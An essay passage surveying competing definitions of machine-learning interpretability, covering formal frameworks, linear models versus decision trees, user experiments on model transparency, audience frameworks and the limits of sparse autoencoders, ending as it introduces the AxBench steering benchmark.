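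Finally, *structural invariance* requires the model to have a form that the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a model with two inputs that tends to output 1 when exactly one of them is 1, like a light with a switch at each end of a staircase. It computes a score and converts it into a probability:

$$\alpha(x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2) + \beta$$

A student in the example can only think in weighted sums, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$. For any weighted sum, the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0). For this model the totals are $2\beta$ and $2\alpha + 2\beta$, so no weighted sum can match it unless $\alpha$ is zero. A researcher can also use the term $\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise 0. Adding this term to a weighted sum, with a weight of $-2\alpha$, can reproduce the model exactly. So the model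 can be interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

### A user whose limits are given

This definition includes the audience, but Barbiero and colleagues treat the hardest question about the audience as already answered when they write that the properties of the user's mental models are "assumed to be given". A real student could memorise the four cases of the staircase light in a minute, but finding out which kinds of model they can reason about would take an experiment.

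*The Standard Interpretable Model* has the same gap. It assumes, among other things, that the model and the user agree on what each concept means, and that the model combines concepts only in ways the user can handle. As the paper points out, a rule with a thousand conditions could be perfectly well defined although no human could make sense of it. But nobody can deduce from these assumptions whether a busy doctor's limit is five conditions or fifty. We can use the mathematics to check whether a model falls within a limit that someone else has measured. This is more than Erasmus and colleagues offer, because it turns an argument about the word "understandable" into a question that psychologists could investigate.

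The definition is also very strict. It excludes many popular methods:

- Saliency maps and weighted sums fitted around one input work with the original inputs, so they don't guarantee a compact summary of what matters.
- Decision trees fail if they branch on single pixels, because a pixel isn't a concept people use.
- Sparse autoencoders fail because, according to Barbiero and colleagues, they have no well-defined structure.

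A medical model may need to guarantee that a patient's estimated risk never falls when a risk factor rises. An ordinary network can't guarantee this, so Barbiero and colleagues would not call it interpretable for that job, however accurate it is. Their conditions must also be met in full. Someone who correctly predicts a network's outputs in 96% of cases fails the condition on prediction, although most people would say that person understands the network fairly well.

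Barbiero and colleagues reply to Murphy's view that interpretability can have no universal definition. By their account, Murphy's reason is that interpretability depends on the user and the task. They answer that three of their four symmetries refer to the user, so the definition can be the same for everyone even though the verdict on a given model varies between users. This is a good answer, since a single definition of "fits" likewise applies to all shoes and feet without requiring one shoe to fit everybody.

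These four symmetries may still not be the right ones. Barbiero and colleagues say that properties such as sparsity, modularity and faithfulness could follow from them, but they mostly give each property a sentence or two and call on other researchers to validate this formally. They also consider the objection that four symmetries may be too few, and reply that researchers can add more or refine the existing ones. This is reasonable for a young theory, but it makes their claim hard to test. If researchers can add a symmetry whenever a property doesn't follow from the existing ones, it's unclear what could show that interpretability has no common basis.

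### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Barbiero and colleagues hope to derive faithfulness, among other properties, but it looks especially difficult because their condition on predicting outputs ignores how the model computes them. Suppose a network computes $|x|$ by adding the activations of two neurons, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$. Someone explains that it squares $x$ and takes the square root, which gives the right output for every input. But when $x$ is −3, the two activations are 0 and 3, and neither is the 9 that squaring would produce.

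Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the model's activations at each layer. They think mechanistic interpretability should aim for explanatory faithfulness, and they set four conditions on its explanations.

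The explanation has to be *model-level*, meaning it is about the network and not about a larger system that uses it. In the loan example, a model-level explanation could cover why the network estimated a 23% risk of default, but not why the bank refused the applicant, because the 20% limit is part of the bank's rules. This restriction matters for modern chatbots, which may combine a network with search tools and other software. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the restriction is a historical accident of the field and that people usually deal with systems rather than bare models.

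The explanation also has to be *ontic*, meaning it may only refer to things that really exist. Their example of a failure is that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation lists causes in order, but the aether doesn't exist. It is harder to tell whether something inside a network is real, so they adapt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. In the loan network, a pattern of activations represents late payments if researchers can read the late payments off it, if the network does worse when they remove that information, and if they can insert the pattern and make the network treat a clean record as a bad one.

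A *causal-mechanistic* explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" mentions only real things, but has no steps. A causal-mechanistic explanation of why a heated metal rod expands is that its atoms vibrate more, which increases the average space between them and makes the rod longer. Lastly, the explanation has to be *falsifiable*, meaning that evidence could show it to be wrong.

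None of these conditions mentions an audience, so a complete list of a network's weights and operations seems to meet all four. It is about the model, everything in it is real, it has no gaps, and anyone can test it by running the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that compress what the network does and that people can understand, rather than such lists, but this requirement reintroduces an audience. They write that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on what the person wants to do with the explanation. Someone who has to guarantee a network's behaviour needs a more precise explanation than someone who only wants to nudge it.

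They also point out that the whole project depends on a conjecture they call Explanatory Optimism. Its weaker form is that people can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of such networks. They offer no argument for it and ask others to try to prove it. If it is false, a network might have a mechanistic explanation that meets their four conditions but uses concepts no human could grasp.

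Other definitions include the audience from the start. *Unboxing the Black Box*, for example, defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into "human-understandable algorithms". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires an explanation to identify particular components, show how they form a circuit, predict behaviour on new examples and hold up under interventions. It adds that an explanation is relative to a particular behaviour and range of examples. This definition specifies what is being explained, but not who has to understand the explanation.

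### Who counts as mechanistic

None of these definitions matches how all researchers use "mechanistic." In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four senses of the word, only two of which are about methods. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms among a network's intermediate representations. In the broad technical sense, it only has to describe something inside the network. The narrow cultural sense covers all work from a particular community, which grew up around AI safety and initially published mostly on blogs and forums. The broad cultural sense covers all research on interpreting AI models, especially language models.

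Whether one of the field's best-known results counts as mechanistic depends on the definition. Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict that "B" comes next, partly through components called induction heads. These locate what came after an earlier "A" and help the model predict the same thing again. This explanation is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense. But some researchers want an even narrower definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads alone don't meet it, because they don't explain how the model recognises that the text is a repeating pattern or how it gets from the earlier "B" to its prediction. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this definition would exclude most of the field's early work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's demand for explanations without gaps seems to have the same effect.

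The cultural senses of "mechanistic interpretability" come from the term's history. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined it and first used it publicly in 2020, to separate the study of circuits in image classifiers from saliency maps. The contrast was useful in computer vision, where saliency maps dominated. The researchers using the term then moved on to language models, where another community had already spent years probing activations and intervening on neurons. Their methods no longer distinguished them from that community, but they kept the name.

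In an influential 2022 guide, Neel Nanda avoided a strict technical definition and said that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that he classified copying activations from one run of a model into another as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. Researchers in the field have since started to use methods closely related to saliency maps, which the term "mechanistic" was meant to exclude. Many researchers from the older community have also begun to call their work mechanistic, partly because the label attracts students and funders.

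Saphra and Wiegreffe rely on the field's history and researchers' public remarks, and they don't measure how often people use each sense. But their account helps explain why a shared definition hasn't emerged. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report that the community still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", although they mention a recent proposal based on causality. Researchers instead assume informally that activations encode variables called features, that successive layers combine these features in circuits, and that the circuits carry out algorithms people can at least partly understand.

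Even "feature" has several meanings. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), it may refer to a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations or a node in a circuit. Two researchers can therefore describe the same state of a network correctly but record different features. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4. A researcher who treats each neuron as a feature will record two features with those values. Another who treats the direction (0.6, 0.8) as the feature will record one feature with the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

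*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a similar variety in what researchers try to explain, from single neurons to the path that a network's state follows over time. This variety needn't be a problem, since biologists also study both cells and organs and know which is which. But someone who reads only that a team has "found the mechanism" behind a behaviour can't tell which kind of thing the team has found.

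### One relation or several requirements

Of the four readings of interpretability, these definitions most support the one that treats it as a relation between a model, an audience and a purpose. Erasmus and colleagues require a person who finds the new explanation more understandable, and Barbiero and colleagues include the user in their mathematics. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the audience out of their conditions but still need it to choose between explanations.

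Purpose plays a smaller part. Barbiero and colleagues describe their definition as specific to a task, but by "task" they mean the output the model has to predict. If an engineer looking for a fault and an applicant contesting a refusal had the same concepts and the same ability to reason, the bank's model would be equally interpretable to both under this definition, although the applicant may only need to know about one late payment.

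It's harder to say whether the four symmetries describe one thing or a cluster, because a model can satisfy some of them and fail others. A small decision tree that branches on pixels has a form people can follow, but uses no concepts they would recognise. A concept bottleneck model that feeds its concepts into an ordinary network uses recognisable concepts, but people can't follow how it combines them. Requiring all four symmetries together wouldn't show that they describe one property, just as a driving licence may require eyesight, theory and road tests without those tests measuring a single ability.

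Barbiero and colleagues think their conditions belong together because the other three all help the user predict the model's outputs. This isn't convincing, because people want more than prediction. The framework in *GFGE* includes capacities that don't obviously help with prediction, such as constructing an account of one result for a particular audience. A patient may understand a doctor's account of one diagnosis without being able to predict what the model would output for anyone else.

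These definitions give the least support to the view that interpretability is a single property of a model. The four conditions on mechanistic explanations come closest to supporting it, because they don't depend on the audience. But they are conditions on explanations, and if a list of weights can satisfy them, every network has an explanation that does, so the conditions can't be used to show that one network is more interpretable than another.

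The definitions also disagree about particular methods. Erasmus and colleagues count a weighted sum fitted around one input as a local, approximate interpretation. Barbiero and colleagues exclude it, and it wouldn't meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions either, because it doesn't trace any steps inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat sparse autoencoders, one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, as a legitimate method that relies on assumptions about how networks store features, but Barbiero and colleagues exclude them. Both methods are among the most widely used in the field, so a little more precision about borderline cases wouldn't settle the disagreement.

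A good definition wouldn't refute the view that interpretability is only a label for means to other goals. Even if a bank's credit model satisfied all four symmetries for every loan officer, the bank might still care only about whether borrowers repay and whether its refusals hold up in court.

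## Whether the different senses go together

Using one word for several properties does little harm if the properties usually occur together. A doctor can call a patient fit without specifying strength or stamina, because people who exercise tend to improve in both. Similarly, "interpretable" can cover both predictable outputs and easily found faults if models that have one usually have the other. Otherwise, a hospital that asks for an interpretable model may get one whose outputs its doctors can predict but whose faults they can't find.

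### Two models that people call interpretable

Most philosophers who write about interpretability study neural networks, which lack it. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, instead studies simple models that machine-learning researchers already call interpretable. He considers only how well a person can understand the function that links a model's inputs to its outputs, not how training produced the model or whether its predictions are true of the world. A broader notion of interpretability will take several forms if this narrow one does.

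Written out, a linear model is a weighted sum of its inputs:

$$f(X) = \beta + w_1X_1 + w_2X_2 + \dots + w_nX_n$$

For example, this linear model estimates the price of an apartment in New York in dollars:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

A decision tree divides the possible inputs into regions and gives the same output everywhere within a region. A small made-up tree for the same job might ask first whether an apartment has more than 1,000 square feet, and then whether it has more than one bathroom:

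| | One bathroom | Two or more bathrooms |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 square feet or less | $700,000 | $1,100,000 |
| More than 1,000 square feet | $1,200,000 | $1,800,000 |

Both models are easy to follow, but they make different questions easy:

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| What does a second bathroom add? | $350,000 in any apartment | $400,000 in a small apartment, $600,000 in a large one |
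| What do 100 more square feet add? | $100,000 in any apartment | Nothing, unless they take the apartment past 1,000 square feet |
| Which apartments cost over $1 million? | Those above 910 square feet with one bathroom, 560 with two or 210 with three | All except small ones with one bathroom |

Anyone can read the first two answers off the linear equation, but the third requires a separate calculation for each number of bathrooms. With the tree, the third answer is the quickest to find.

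Räz attributes the difference to how people come to understand the two models. They can understand a linear model from the bottom up, because a change in one input has the same effect everywhere, so what they learn about one apartment applies to all the others. They have to understand a tree from the top down, starting with the whole set of splits, because they can't infer its behaviour in one region from its behaviour in another. A large enough tree can also fit any finite set of data perfectly, so only small trees are interpretable.

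Räz looks for a mathematical property that would explain why both linear models and decision trees are interpretable, and doesn't find one. Linear functions are smooth, while the outputs of trees jump. The only functions that belong to both families are constants, such as a model that gives every apartment the same price. Such a model is as interpretable as a model can be, but is of little use for estimating the price of a particular apartment.

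### Two more general models

Räz then asks what happens when researchers make these models more flexible. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

$$f(X) = \alpha + f_1(X_1) + f_2(X_2) + \dots + f_n(X_n)$$

The price might rise steeply with size up to 1,500 square feet and then level off. A person can plot and study each curve separately, because the effect of changing one input never depends on the others. For the same reason, such a model can't learn that a second bathroom is worth less in a tiny apartment than in a large one.

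The other model, multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), can learn this. It uses pieces that are zero on one side of a threshold and a straight line on the other. The training procedure adds the pieces that reduce the error most, sometimes multiplying several together, and later removes the least useful ones. A made-up result for an apartment with $s$ square feet and $b$ bathrooms could be

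$$600{,}000 + 1{,}000\max(0,\ s-700) + 500\max(0,\ s-700)\max(0,\ b-1)$$

In this model a second bathroom adds nothing to an apartment of 700 square feet, but $150,000 to one of 1,000 square feet.

With both additive models and MARS, people use the equation to see which inputs act alone and which act jointly, then examine the parts one by one, usually by plotting them. This two-step routine is the closest thing Räz finds to a common core. But additive models allow complicated curves and no interactions, while MARS allows interactions but keeps the pieces simple. MARS also combines both older ideas of simplicity, since the score used to choose its final size penalises extra variables as well as extra splits. No theory determines how to balance the two, so users have to choose.

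Räz draws four dimensions from these cases. A model is less interpretable if it has more inputs, if it is larger, if the effect of a single input is less like a straight line, and if more inputs interact in more complicated ways. There is no obvious way to combine these into a single score. For example, a small decision tree can combine four inputs and still be easy to follow, since each step is a yes-or-no question. A rule that a model stops being interpretable once more than two inputs interact, because people can no longer plot the result, would wrongly exclude this tree.

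Räz places deep networks at the bad end of all four dimensions, so people can say that a small tree is more interpretable than an image classifier without specifying a sense. They need to specify one when each model is better on a different dimension, as with additive models and MARS. Treating interpretability as a single property therefore works in extreme cases, which may be why doing so seems natural.

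Räz concludes that even this narrow kind of interpretability is heterogeneous, as Lipton said of interpretability in general. But he doesn't think it is ill-defined, because for each class of model one can state clearly what a person understands and how. He compares it to mathematical proof, where different theorems need different methods but mathematicians can still check whether a given proof is acceptable. He sees no reason to follow Krishnan's suggestion to give up interpretability as a goal in its own right.

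The comparison with proofs is only partly convincing. Whatever its method, a proof must show that the theorem follows from the axioms. Räz has no equally precise standard for whether someone has grasped a function. He relies on two tests from the philosophy of science: whether a person can work out what would change if the inputs changed, and whether they can anticipate the model's general behaviour without calculating. The linear model and the tree already perform differently on these tests, depending on the question. His second conclusion shows that researchers can define a sense of interpretability for each class of model, but not that the senses belong together.

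### Lipton's doubts about linear models

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are interpretable by nature. A linear model with thousands of inputs is harder to follow step by step than a compact network. Networks also usually work on raw or lightly processed inputs, while a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to match their accuracy. An engineer who chooses the linear model may therefore gain guarantees about training but end up with inputs that mean nothing to a reader.

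Lipton also warns that the weights can be fragile. A model may associate flu vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs include things like old age. Suppose there are 1,000 old people and 1,000 young people:

| Group | Vaccinated | Caught flu if vaccinated | Caught flu if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 10% | 20% |
| Young | 200 | 1% | 2% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 8.2% | 5.6% |

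The vaccine halves the risk in both groups, but vaccinated people catch flu more often overall because most of them are old. A linear model with vaccination as its only input will give it a weight of plus 2.6 percentage points. Adding age as an input changes that weight to minus 5.5.

Räz agrees that size matters, but replies that it matters for every kind of model and that interpretability comes in degrees. A linear model with 1,000 inputs is less interpretable than one with five. On fragility, he distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the world with a model. Both flu models are easy to understand in the first sense, since each weight correctly describes how that model's output changes, so the reversal is a problem only for someone who wants to learn about flu.

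This is a fair reply, but most people who read the weights of a medical model do want to learn about the disease. Someone who reads "plus 2.6" may understand the first model perfectly and conclude that the vaccine is harmful. Lipton mentions a real model with a similar problem, which predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A doctor who used it to decide who needed urgent care would have sent home patients with asthma who needed treatment. So a model can be easy to understand in the first sense and misleading in the second.

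### What people can do with a visible model

Räz's comparison is about what a person could work out in principle, and his examples come from textbooks. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested what people do, in four experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States. They treat interpretability as a latent property, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers can change things that might affect it, such as the number of inputs, and measure things it might affect, such as whether people notice errors.

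In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of Manhattan. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Four groups also had a model, and all four saw the same predictions. The researchers varied only how they presented the model. It used either two of the facts (the linear model above) or all eight, and people either could or couldn't see its weights. A fifth group had no model.

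After ten practice apartments, each person with a model guessed what it would predict for a new apartment, saw the prediction, and then made their own estimate of the price. The averages for ten ordinary apartments were:

| Model | Error in guessing the prediction | Gap between own estimate and prediction | Error in estimating the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
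| Two inputs, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight inputs, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

The first column shows simulatability. Seeing the model's weights reduced people's errors by more than a third when the model had two inputs but didn't help when it had eight, so transparency improved simulatability only for the smaller model.

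The second column shows how closely people followed the model. They should have followed it more closely, because its average error was about $180,000 and theirs was over $230,000. The researchers expected people to rely more on a simple model they could see than on one with eight hidden weights, but found no significant difference between the two groups. People with the simple visible model said they were slightly more confident in it, but this difference did not recur in the second experiment.

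To test whether people would catch a mistake, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms squeezed into 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction is absurdly high:

$$350{,}000 \times 3 + 1{,}000 \times 726 - 260{,}000 = 1{,}516{,}000$$

People who could see the weights stayed closer to this prediction than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. In both experiments, people also estimated the price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000. The two-input model predicted $1,190,000, and people without a model gave more accurate estimates than people with one.

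The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd floor plan. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-input model, and half of them saw a warning whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the mistake when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one. These results fit the distraction explanation but don't rule out others. In a pilot study, people who had seen the simple model's weights priced new apartments more as the model would, even before they saw its prediction, so seeing the weights may also lead people to learn a model's mistakes.

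The mistake comes from the simple form that makes the model easy to read. A linear model or a generalised additive model has to add the same amount to the predicted price for a third bathroom in every apartment. A tree or a MARS model could learn that a third bathroom adds little to the price of a small apartment, but people would have found it harder to read off how much a bathroom adds.

These results count against the idea that interpretability is one latent property. Psychologists infer general intelligence because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Here, for the same audience, visible weights helped people predict the simple model's output, didn't help them follow its predictions, and made them worse at catching its mistakes.

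Someone could reply that only the first of these is interpretability and the other two are benefits people hope to get from it. On this view, the experiments found a more interpretable model that lacked those benefits. This view is consistent, but it means that a buyer who asks for an interpretable model in order to catch its mistakes is asking for the wrong thing.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge limits to their experiments, which used amateurs, one task and one family of linear models. Participants may also have found the two inputs an odd choice, since they could see six other facts about each apartment that the model did not use.

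### Whether explanations improve decisions

Doctors have more at stake than online workers and know more about their subject. In 2025, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reported on 76 dermatologists who diagnosed melanoma first with an AI system's diagnosis alone and then with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on patients with and without the disease, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with the explanations. Thirty-four of them did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same, so most didn't improve, though some of these individual changes may be due to chance.

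Other studies find smaller effects. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant. In *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, Haag (2024) combined the results of many such experiments and found that people did better with the help of AI systems that explain their outputs, but that the explanations were not the main reason.

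*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests why the results vary so much. It re-analyses two earlier experiments, in which people had to detect deceptive texts or judge whether a text was positive or negative. Explanations reliably helped with the first task, where few people know the signs of deception. They made little difference to the second because most readers can already tell when a text is negative, so the explanations gave them little useful new information. Whether an explanation helps therefore depends partly on what its audience already knows, which an engineer can't learn by examining the model.

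People can also like an explanation that doesn't help them. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians tried to recognise genetic conditions from photographs of faces. They found the AI system's support useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their diagnoses. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations that a language model had written to be more or less persuasive. When people saw only the AI's prediction, 24 of 80 were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones. Researchers who measured interpretability by asking people how convincing they found an explanation might therefore pick the version that makes decisions worse.

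### One model, several audiences

In the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the apartment with three bathrooms by reading the model's visible weights and looking for inputs that it would misprice. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Yet seeing the same weights led participants to overlook the mistake.

Orgad and colleagues list five audiences for research on interpretability and the kind of output each needs. The bank's loan network can illustrate all of them (the examples are made up):

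| Audience | Output they need | Example for the loan network |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and researchers | Analysis of single training examples, and ways to change behaviour | The past loans that led the network to penalise one postal district |
| Deployment engineers | Explanations of errors | Why estimates jumped after the bank changed its application form |
| Domain experts | Explanations in terms of their field | Two late payments raised the estimate from 15% to 23% |
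| End users | A brief rationale in plain terms | "A clean payment record would lower your estimated risk" |
| Policymakers and auditors | Summaries of the whole system | Refusals and errors for each group of applicants |

The applicant doesn't fit neatly into this table, because someone can be refused a loan without ever using the system. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett et al., 2018) covers this case by distinguishing six roles: those who build a system, those who operate it, those who make decisions based on its output, those affected by the decisions, those whose data was used in training, and those who inspect the system. One person can have several roles. A former borrower who applies again may be affected by the network's output and also have a record in its training data.

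In his 2021 framework, Carlos Zednik pays more attention to what each person asks. As Räz summarises it, people may want to know what a model does, how it does it, or why, where "why" concerns the model's relation to the world. For the loan network, the first question might be whether late payments raise the estimate, the second which layers combine them with income, and the third whether people who pay late default more often. A developer who wants to speed up the network needs the second answer, and a regulator who doubts that the rule is fair needs the third. Räz argues that the first question has priority, because people can't ask why a model behaves in a certain way until they know, at least roughly, what it does. If so, the senses aren't wholly independent, although answering the first question doesn't answer the others.

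No single explanation yields all the outputs in the table. An auditor can't calculate refusal rates from the loan officer's account of one applicant, and the officer can't work out that account from the rates. But the outputs all describe the same network, so they mustn't contradict each other. If late payments raised the applicant's estimate, a developer who deletes them from the record should see the estimate fall. One audience can therefore help correct what another believes. Orgad and colleagues point out that a clinician's complaint about an unreliable explanation may alert engineers to a fault.

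An explanation's accuracy and ease of use can vary separately, even for one audience. Orgad and colleagues call understandability "orthogonal to faithfulness". For example, the list of 11 million weights was faithful, but a radiologist could not use it.

### Whether "interpretable" is like "legible"

None of this makes the concept incoherent. Legibility also depends on the reader and the conditions, and the word still has a clear meaning. A pharmacist may be able to read a doctor's handwriting when the patient can't, and a driver may be able to read a road sign at 50 metres but not at 200. People name the reader and the conditions when they matter, and leave them out when everyone knows them. The audience frameworks show that claims about interpretability need at least this much detail.

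Beisbart and Räz suggest that interpretability might be the degree to which people can understand a model as a whole, with the different questions as parts of that understanding. Philosophers call the grasp of a whole subject objectual understanding, and distinguish it from understanding why something happened. Someone who understands the First World War in this way can answer questions about its causes, course and effects. Beisbart and Räz accept that this approach may not produce a unified picture.

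The comparison with legibility explains why a model can be interpretable to an engineer but not to an applicant. It explains the apartment experiments less well, because there the measures disagreed within one group of people. Someone who can make out the letters of a text can usually also read it aloud, copy it and notice a misprint. In the experiments, seeing the model's weights made it easier for people to work out its predictions but harder to notice its mistakes.

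One could keep the relational view by treating predicting a model and catching its mistakes as different purposes, so that interpretability is a relation between a model, an audience and one particular task. This is accurate, but if every measure has its own purpose, the view leads to nearly the same predictions as the view that interpretability is a cluster of separate properties. The relational view adds to the cluster view only if several measures agree for a reasonably broad purpose, such as helping loan officers decide which refusals to overturn. The apartment experiments come close to testing this. Their participants had the single goal of estimating prices well, and the measures still disagreed.

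The evidence so far covers only a few tasks, and the measures may agree more closely for experts who have used a model for years. Until someone shows this, "interpretable to loan officers" will be less informative than "legible to pharmacists", because the first phrase doesn't specify whether the officers can predict the model's output, know when to follow it or notice when it is wrong.

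## Judging progress by useful tasks

Showing people a model's weights can help them in one way and hinder them in another, so anyone who wants to call it progress has to decide which result matters. For people who think interpretability is only a means to other goals, that depends on the goal. On this view, a new way of explaining the bank's loan network is an advance if the bank wrongly refuses fewer applicants, finds faults sooner or answers complaints better, and a cheaper method wouldn't have done as well. A better score on a measure that only interpretability researchers use doesn't count until it leads to an improvement of this kind.

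Sparse autoencoders are the main example of this dispute. Researchers kept improving them by the field's own measures, but some of the same researchers were disappointed when they later tried the autoencoders on ordinary tasks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons are hard to interpret partly because many respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction across many neurons and packs the directions closely together. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to recover these directions.

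It starts from the activations $x$ at one point in the original network, typically a few thousand numbers. An encoder computes a value for each item in a much longer list, which may have 131,000 items, and sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. A decoder then multiplies each remaining value by that item's direction and adds up the results to make a copy of the activations, $\hat{x}$:

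$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the threshold step, $z$ is the list of values, and training sets the weights $W$ and $b$. The aim of training is to make this total small:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the copy is from the original. The second counts the items with non-zero values, and researchers choose $\lambda$ to set the penalty for each one. An autoencoder that uses fewer items is sparser, which matters because a person can read a list of twenty items but not a list of thousands.

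Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 5, and one learned item is the direction (0.6, 0.8). The best copy using only this item is 5.8 times the direction, or (3.48, 4.64). The reconstruction error is $0.48^2 + 0.36^2 = 0.36$. Adding the item (0, 1) makes an exact copy possible, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 5). With a penalty of $\lambda$ per item, the total is $0.36 + \lambda$ for one item and $2\lambda$ for two, so one item gives the lower total whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.36. Researchers can nearly always lower the error by allowing more items, so they compare designs by their error at the same sparsity.

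The items come without names, so researchers usually have a language model read the texts that produce an item's highest values and write a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

### A lower error that nobody could interpret

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to turn any set of activations into something a person could read. It found designs with lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but in December 2025 it concluded that it had learned little from this about whether that hope was realistic. Perfect reconstruction would have been a great result, but the team thought it very unlikely, and nobody knew how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful for a given task.

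The missing part includes meaningful information. When researchers made autoencoders larger, the new items captured concepts that the smaller ones had left in the error. The error is an average over many activations, so it doesn't show which information is missing.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, had shown in 2025 why this matters. They chose the task of detecting when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful, which can be described without mentioning interpretability. Some users disguised their requests with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training.

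Their baseline was a linear probe, trained on labelled prompts, that takes a weighted sum of all the activations at one layer. They compared it with probes that used the values of only one or a few autoencoder items. They expected these sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a full probe can rely on any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless prompts in its training data, while a few meaningful items should capture only the harm.

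They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 for the main test. The test prompts came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks from the training prompts. Some were harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat the text in capital letters. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

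The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe with a single autoencoder item could not fit the training prompts. With about 20 items, the sparse probe did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations instead of the originals. This lowered the score by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, where the share of pairs the probe ranked wrongly rose from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty.

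Smith and colleagues are unsure why the autoencoder lost. It may have failed to learn the right concepts, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts the network uses, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might lose to a linear probe. They don't treat one failure as decisive, but they argue that if autoencoders were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they clearly beat simpler methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) adds to the negative evidence by showing that simple baselines matched autoencoders on several tasks where autoencoders had at first looked promising. A post about the same work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

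### AxBench and a partial rebuttal

Researchers had also hoped to control models with autoencoders. If an item stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, adding its direction to the activations should make the model talk about the bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of steering with ordinary ways of controlling a model. It used 500 concepts at each of two layers in each of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

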